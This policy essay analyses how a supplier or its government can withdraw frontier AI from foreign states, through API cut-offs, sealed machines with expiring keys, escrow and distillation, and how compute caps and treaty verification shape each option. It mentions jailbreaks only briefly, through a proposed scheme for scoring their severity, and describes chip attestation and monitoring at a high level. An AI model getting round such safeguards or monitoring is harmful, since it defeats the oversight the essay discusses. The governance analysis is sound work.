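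The November rule that removed the entry for weights also tightened controls on chips, which affects the sealed machines that contain them. Sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. Government agencies in Singapore were early customers for Gemini on local servers. A new or replacement server for them would probably need a licence, and Cirrascale updates machines that never connect to a network by replacing them.

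The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Russia or other countries under an American arms embargo.

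The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. The limit also applies if a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later rents them to such a customer.

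Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The US government can threaten a Malaysian data centre owner's supply of new chips, and the owner will probably close the account itself, without the US having to turn off the chips already there. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses such access entirely.

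The rule targets America's rivals, not the allies who might receive shared AI, but its method would work against any state that rents foreign chips. Recipients of rented compute can lose it for foreign policy reasons, just as recipients of API access can. The customers in this case did have 90 days' warning, compared with 90 minutes for Anthropic.

### How long each option keeps working

A supplier or its government can withdraw access in three ways. Legal revocation makes further supply unlawful. Contractual revocation ends the recipient's right to use the model. Technical revocation makes the model stop working. The June 2026 order was a legal revocation that bound only Anthropic, but foreign users lost the models at once because Anthropic ran them. If a foreign ministry had held the weights on its own hardware, the same order would have stopped new deliveries, but the ministry could have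 kept running the model it already had.

| Arrangement | What makes the model stop | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| API, or a tuned model on the supplier's computers | The supplier disables it | Hours, in June 2026 |
| Connected sealed machine | The supplier stops answering the machine's heartbeat signal | A little over 30 minutes in Google's product |
| Air-gapped sealed machine | The key expires, a restart requires a new key, or someone removes the machine | Until the expiry date, if there is one; otherwise possibly years |
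| Escrowed weights released into a sealed machine | The key holders decline to renew | Until the current period ends |
| Distilled model or released weights | Nothing under the supplier's control | Never |
| Rented chips | The cloud provider closes the account | Hours if it chooses; 90 days under the November rule |

A connected sealed machine can thus stop working as quickly as an API, even though the state owns the hardware. Deciding to cut off access may take longer than doing it. Anthropic's staff and officials argued for hours before the letter arrived, though the company was technically able to act earlier.

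Sealed machines also differ from an ordinary API in that the supplier knows exactly which country each one is in and can stop it without affecting the others. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so American companies also lost their best model under the order, and they complained loudly. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Being able to stop only one country's machines protects other customers from a quarrel with that state, but it also makes a cut-off easier for the supplier's government, because fewer Americans would lobby on the state's behalf.

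For an air-gapped machine, the supplier can choose the delay in advance by giving the key an expiry date. Suppose each key lasts 90 days and the supplier delivers a new one every 30. If relations break down, the recipient still has 60 to 90 days of access. It could have kept running through the 18-day June suspension with weeks to spare, or used the time to move to another model. The supplier knows that the model will stop within 90 days, provided nobody has extracted the weights. The machine would need a clock that its host could not turn back, and both sides would need a safe way to deliver keys, such as a courier with a smart card.

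The US Commerce Department could still interfere with such an arrangement by treating each new key as a new transfer of the model that requires a licence. The recipient would then be guaranteed only the 60 days it already has keys for, whatever the contract promised for later years. No contract can oblige an American company to break American law, so a longer guarantee has to come from the US government.

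Contracts are more useful for dealing with what remains after access ends. A supplier can require the recipient to delete software installed on its premises, certify the deletion and admit an inspector. For a distilled model, this gives the supplier little more than a promise. It can be quite effective for a sealed machine, because the files on the disks are encrypted. An inspector only has to see the key destroyed, unless someone has already obtained the decrypted weights.

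### What the recipient keeps

Withdrawing access does not undo work already done. A ministry keeps its translated archives, the reports it has received and the software the model has written. If a model has found 200 security flaws in a hospital's network and the hospital has repaired 150 of them, the repairs remain in place and the hospital still has the list of the other 50. Even brief access therefore has some permanent benefit, particularly for one-off jobs, so a state that doubts its supplier should do those first.

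The recipient also keeps the example answers and graders it wrote for fine-tuning, its test questions, and the index of documents it built for the model to search. All of these can help it set up a replacement. If the state owns the server, technicians can reinstall the server's software and run an open-weight model on it instead.

Trained staff may be the most valuable thing left. Officials who have learned to divide a job into steps, write clear instructions and catch a model's mistakes can use those skills with any supplier's model. But people also forget how to do the work the model did for them. A tax office that has let its translators go will still have a good translated archive, but nobody to translate new letters.

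Any service that runs continuously on a model stops when access to that model is withdrawn. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised affected businesses to look for every tool, agent and workflow that could call the suspended models, including those that automatically switch to a supplier's newest model, and to reroute or disable them. A government has the same task on a larger scale, and few have a complete list of the software that depends on a particular model.

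The June case was mild. Fable 5 had been public for only three days and only a few partners had Mythos 5, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on either, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. An order covering all of a supplier's models after five years of daily use would do far more harm, but no state has yet faced one.

### Why the power to withdraw discourages dependence

A recipient can weigh the risk of losing a model against the benefit of using it. Suppose that the model brings a benefit *B* each year, compared with the best model that nobody can take away. A sudden cut-off would cost *L*, and its chance in any year is *p*. Relying on the model is then worthwhile if

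*B* > *pL*.

Suppose a tax authority gains $10 million a year from using a foreign model but would lose $50 million if access were cut off. It should rely on the model only if it puts the chance of a cut-off below 20 per cent a year. If it spends $1 million a year keeping an open-weight model installed and tested, its net gain falls to $9 million, but the loss from a cut-off falls to $15 million. It can then accept a cut-off risk of up to 60 per cent a year.

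A fallback therefore makes a recipient more willing to use a model that its supplier can withdraw. Whether the supplier should welcome this depends on why it wants the power to withdraw the model. If it wants to stop a dangerous use, the fallback does no harm, because the supplier can still turn off the dangerous model. A good fallback does weaken the supplier's position if its government wants leverage over the recipient, which would now lose only $15 million if the model were withdrawn. A supplier state that helps its partners build fallbacks gives them some evidence that its motive is safety.

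The power to withdraw access can drive customers away even if it is never used. The University of Surrey compares this to satellite navigation. The possibility of the United States denying others the GPS signal helped persuade Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, all at great expense, even though they could already use GPS.

Few states can afford to copy a frontier model in the same way, so most will hedge more cheaply. RUSI expects many to use open-weight models, even though these are some months behind the frontier. It points to Singapore's national programme, which builds on the Chinese Qwen models, and to Huawei's marketing of DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. If many states do this, the United States will have given up some of its ability to monitor how others use AI in order to keep its ability to turn American models off.

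A supplier could reduce the conflict by limiting its own discretion. Anthropic has proposed a way to score the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The score would depend on four things:

- how much the technique adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
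- how easily other people could find it.

A contract between states could allow immediate withdrawal only above an agreed score and require 60 days' notice otherwise. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the June order would have scored very low on the first point. The government disagreed, so the contract would also have to specify who does the scoring. The recipient would gain little from such a clause if the supplier's own government did it.

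### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic

The American government has itself objected to relying on a supplier that keeps influence over its models. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The company had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the department would not accept restrictions on lawful use.

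Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation in court. The designation was still in force in June, according to Forecast International's defence-market analysis *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), although some lawyers had predicted in March that it would quickly fail. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

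The argument has some force. An army that plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will behave as it did in tests, and a supplier that can update or restrict the model could change how it behaves. A foreign ministry could raise the same concern about any API or connected machine.

But technical influence cannot be the whole explanation. In February the Pentagon had accepted a contract under which OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, runs and updates its own safety classifiers, and rules out much the same uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The Pentagon was evidently willing to tolerate continuing influence from a supplier it trusted, and the Californian court's finding of retaliation suggests that the dispute was partly about something else. Foreign procurement officials could apply the appeals court's reasoning to every American supplier, and they would have to count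 the Commerce Department among those able to influence the model.

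## Under a compute cap, which recipients should get which option?

A small state usually does best with a sealed machine, a distilled model as a fallback, and a share in an escrowed model. A middle power with its own data centre can run a tuned model on its own chips, under inspection, and can also bargain for escrow. A rival of the supplier should get answers but no frontier weights. A compute cap affects all three choices because it limits what the recipient could train without help, and because each option uses the permitted compute differently.

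### How much training each option uses

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to work out the model's prediction. It does about four more to work back from the error to a correction for each weight. Only active parameters count, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 billion tokens therefore takes

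6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become the standard level for extra government scrutiny. The tuning job uses about 1/170,000 of that compute. The table compares the job with larger ones and with the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Job | Operations | Share of a 10<sup>26</sup> run | Under the draft treaty |
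|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.0006% | Allowed without approval |
| Continuing its training on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.6% | Banned |
| Training a 20-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.24% | Needs approval |
| Running the model for 10 million people for a year, at 10,000 tokens a day each | 7.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.3% | No limit on operations |

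The draft prohibits the second job but allows the third because it sets a stricter limit for "post-training", which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The limit is 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. For the model in the table, that allows about 170 billion tokens of extra training, probably more text than most small languages have in digital form.

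The state could train on only the first 17 billion of those tokens without supervision. Beyond that, it would have to open its training code and data to the treaty's staff, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A ministry that wanted to train on tax records would have a strong reason to stay below the limit.

Distillation raises the further question of whether the teacher's compute counts toward the limit, since the teacher has to process the text too. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to process 2 trillion tokens, more than the student's own training takes. The total is still below the limit for new models, but with twice as much text, the run would be legal only if the teacher's share did not count. A supplier could avoid the problem by distilling its models before the agreement took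 effect.

These numbers are hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to confirm developers' reported training compute. They also can't tell whether a developer has avoided a threshold by distilling, fine-tuning or splitting up a run. An agreement would at least have to count the compute from successive tunings of the same model together, or a state could replace one banned run with ten small ones.

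### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning needs separate accounting because the formula counts only the tokens used for training. The model must first generate answers, at two operations per parameter for each token, and the platform may discard most of them. Suppose the model in the table generates 10 billion tokens, a second model of the same size grades them all, and the platform trains on the best tenth. Generation and grading each take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and training takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The total is nearly eight times what the formula gives.

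The number of operations may also be a poor guide to how much the model improves. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, but worry that a new method could get far more out of fine-tuning or inference and undermine the agreement with little warning.

Inference doesn't change the weights, but the year of national use in the table takes seven times as many operations as the draft allows for training a new model. If inference and training shared one allowance, a state would have to choose between using its model and improving it. So if a cap limits inference, it should do so through the number of chips. It can't ignore inference completely, because a model's answers can be used to train another model. Scher and colleagues also accept that inference would need controls once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

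### Counting the chips in a sealed machine

An API or a tuning service runs on the supplier's chips. A sealed machine is in the recipient's country, so it counts toward the recipient's share if the agreement limits hardware.

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters applies to memory as well as speed. A server with eight H200s, like the one Google specifies for Gemini, is below both limits because it is as fast as eight H100s and has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, while the limit is 1.28. Two of these servers in one building would exceed the memory limit. A single server with eight newer B200s would exceed the speed limit, since it is as fast as about 18 H100s.

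A server below the limit can still do a lot of training. If the host used the eight H200s for its own training, at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about five weeks and 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that states may be able to combine small clusters for a large training run, and that current inference chips are still too useful for training.

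A sealed machine is easier to supervise than loose chips, because inspectors can use its attestation to check that it is running only an approved inference program. The attestation is reliable only while the seal is intact, so the chips should still count under an agreement, but the agreement could allow the machine to run without a resident inspector.

The supplier should also register the machine on delivery, because nobody is likely to find it later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight treaty proposals and concludes that tracking new chips from the factory can work at any scale, but finding hidden ones becomes impractical as the permitted cluster shrinks. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A sealed server draws about 10 kilowatts.

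### Why a copy is worth more under a cap

Without a cap, better models soon overtake any model that a state holds in escrow or on its own disks. If a cap holds and also slows algorithmic progress, the state's copy could stay close to the best available for years, which would make escrow and distillation much more valuable to the recipient.

For the same reason, a stolen copy would stay dangerous for longer. The supplier's usual threat, to withhold later models, would also be weaker because there would be fewer to withhold. Under a cap, a supplier should therefore be stricter about which weights it ships, and it needs another way to enforce the contract, such as control over replacement chips.

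### A small state without a large data centre

A state of 2 million people with its own language, a competent civil service and a few server rooms might want help with taxes, health records and defending its networks. It could never have afforded a frontier training run, so it gives up very little by signing the cap. Its main danger is losing the service, because it has little to bargain with and few engineers who could build a replacement. The supplier's main worry is that a third country will steal the machine.

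One sealed server would meet much of the need. A server with eight H200s, running at a tenth of its top speed for an eight-hour day, could process about 110 million tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters. That is enough for more than 5,000 officials to use 20,000 tokens each. Staff whose work isn't secret could use an ordinary API.

The state should also ask for a distilled model trained on plenty of text in its language, with hazardous biology left out. A model with 20 billion parameters would run on a single chip, so the state could keep using it if it lost the server. This model would be too weak for some jobs, especially network defence, so the state also needs a claim on a stronger one. The state could share an escrow deposit with other small states, covering the model in the sealed server and its successor. Sharing would divide the cost, and a supplier would find it more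 awkward to break a promise to ten governments than to one.

If an open-weight model already handled the language well, the state could do without the distilled one. A state that feared invasion would want a key that lasted through a long blockade, but an occupying army might then capture a machine that still worked.

### A middle power with a data centre

The second recipient has 50 million people and a data centre with 20,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. It wants to adapt models deeply for its industries and public services and use them at scale. At 40 per cent of their top speed, its chips could do 10<sup>23</sup> operations in three and a half hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in under five months. The main danger is therefore breakout. With unsealed frontier weights, this state could train away the safeguards and start improving the model before inspectors could react.

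The country could train an early checkpoint further on its own text, using the supplier's computers, then run the resulting model on sealed machines in its own data centre. A thousand chips, a twentieth of the total, would serve more than 600,000 people at the rate above. Inspectors would monitor the rest of the data centre. Neutral states would each hold part of the key to an escrowed copy of the model, and the country could run open-weight models on its remaining chips as a fallback.

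A supplier might agree because this country would bring its own chips, which would ease the supplier's shortage. Leicht points out that serving a frontier model takes so much computing power that suppliers run short, and each new customer competes with the others for chips.

Leicht proposes that American allies offer cheap energy to American cloud companies that build data centres in their countries, in return for guaranteed frontier access. A company that broke its promise would lose power to its data centre, and the industry would lobby Washington against any order to cut the country off. In June, however, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, so lobbying would probably shorten a suspension rather than prevent it.

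The combination would be worth much less if a foreign company owned the data centre, because the owner could then refuse to run the escrowed model. If the cap were high and partners were willing, the country might do better to build its own model.

### A rival of the supplier

The third recipient is a rival that trains its own frontier models, some months behind the supplier's, and has skilled intelligence services. Signing a cap might keep it in second place for years, so it wants a share of the benefits and evidence that the leader is not secretly pulling ahead. The main danger for the supplier is theft. A sealed machine would probably end up in a state laboratory, and the rival's developers would learn from the weights how to improve their own models. The rival would also distrust the machine, because it might contain a hidden way to record the rival's secrets.

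The supplier could safely offer API access for agreed civilian purposes such as medicine, with limits on volume to slow distillation. It could also hand over distilled models no more capable than the rival's own. Dennis and colleagues cite as a precedent the tracking data that the United States gives other governments, including China's, to help prevent satellite collisions. They suggest that a dominant United States might share some benefits of AI with its competitors to reassure them that their basic interests were safe, though the politics would be difficult.

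Information may matter to rivals as much as access. Belfield would exclude rivals from a joint American-led AI project because of the risk of espionage, but would show them edited risk assessments and test results. These would give them some assurance about what the project was building without helping them catch up.

API access would be far too little if the leader asked the rival to close its frontier programme. The leader might later become strong enough to break its promises without fear of punishment, so the rival would want some control from the start. For example, it might demand a share of the key needed to run the leader's most advanced model. Either Washington or Beijing seems unlikely to grant that today.

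### Access in exchange for restraint

Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines sharing economic gains and transferring technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Belfield's version is a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would export large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states certified as following an international agency's safety rules. He thinks this is enforceable because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so states can't stockpile them for long. A state that lost its certificate could keep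 running its existing machines while it argued its case, so the penalty is gentler than switching off a model.

Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and divide states into haves and have-nots, and that it might antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already encourage smuggling, and that his scheme at least gives excluded states a way to join. This answer is fair for China but weaker for Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips and would face a new condition.

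The supplier may also fail to deliver, or attach conditions that keep the recipient dependent. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues warn against deals that forbid the recipient to develop competing models or tie it to the supplier's cloud. They note that many technology transfers under the Kyoto climate protocol had intellectual property clauses that made the technology hard for recipients to adapt. Escrow and distilled models partly address this objection, because the recipient gets something that a later government in the supplier country can't easily take back.

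Rewarding states for restraint can also give them a reason to start threatening AI programmes, if the states with the most threatening programmes get the best terms. Basing the reward on population or need would avoid this, but would offer too little to persuade a rival to give up a large programme.

### Whether access matters more than ownership

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the company Sakana AI, drew a different lesson from the June order. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (2026), he argues that leads in AI disappear within months, so a country could spend tens of billions on a model that soon falls behind. He would rather see governments employ their own experts to test models and use several that they can easily switch between, since a supplier gains little by cutting off a customer that can move to a competitor.

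This protects well against one company failing, but less well against a government that can give orders to several companies. Ito says America's allies should make preserving access their first priority, and he appeals to the security interests they share with Washington, but the June order applied to them anyway. His customers could turn to Chinese models if they trusted them enough for government work.

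A compute cap further weakens the argument against a state owning a model, because models would go out of date more slowly. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would also run the executive council that oversees the treaty. A state in dispute with the council might lose access to suppliers in both countries at once, and would then benefit from having at least one good model of its own.

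### Whether middle powers should build together

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a plan for middle powers to develop frontier AI together. It argues that states become dependent if they rely on American or Chinese systems and weak if they avoid them. In its view, importing closed models, adopting open ones and backing national companies each fail on capability, independence or cost, so it recommends a partnership that pools chips, researchers and data.

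The plan estimates that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it is the number who might have a reason to return, whether or not they would.

The level of the cap could decide whether the plan is possible. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the partnership could lawfully train up to the limit and would no longer have to keep up with a rising target. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips, could finish a run of that size in about four months if each chip is about as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 per cent of its top speed. Under the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, the partnership could not even train a model like DeepSeek-R1.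 Middle powers should therefore negotiate as hard over the limit as over access.

Dennis and colleagues report a concern that more competition at the frontier could push developers to cut back on safety testing. The partnership would still need American chips. Supporters reply that it would leave members with better researchers, data and infrastructure even if it never reached the frontier. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build frontier systems now, but wants them to keep some ability to build in case they lose access.

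The project would take years, and its members could use sealed machines and escrow in the meantime. They would have to refuse any supply contract that barred them from developing a competing model.

### Whether restricting weights makes the world less safe

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative hides the risk without reducing it. By December 2025 American authorities had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that year, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. Gomes also cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips. In other countries, a government may have to choose between running a small downloaded model and sending its data abroad.

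The evidence shows that people evade controls on chips and office software, but not that withholding a frontier model's weights causes more harm than releasing them. A ministry that cannot download the best model is more likely to use an API or a weaker open model than to turn to smugglers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a single leak might do more damage than years of unauthorised office use.

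Gomes's remedy is more persuasive, and it resembles a sealed machine. He proposes three rules for chips with built-in security:

- they keep a signed record of large training runs;
- they tie each copy of the most capable models to a particular attested machine;
- they report regularly to an oversight body, and work less well if they miss a report.

Disconnected machines could run on licences that someone renews by hand. Bodies under the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would do the checking, so that rich countries would not be the only judges. Such a body could also hold the keys for the small state's sealed server, which would make it much harder for the supplier to cut the state off unilaterally.

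Older chips without these features will stay in use for years, and anyone can run a downloaded model on them. The rules could therefore govern sealed models but not open weights already released. Even so, Gomes's argument is a good reason for a supplier that won't release its weights to offer a sealed machine, because a state that gets nothing will probably use whatever it can download.
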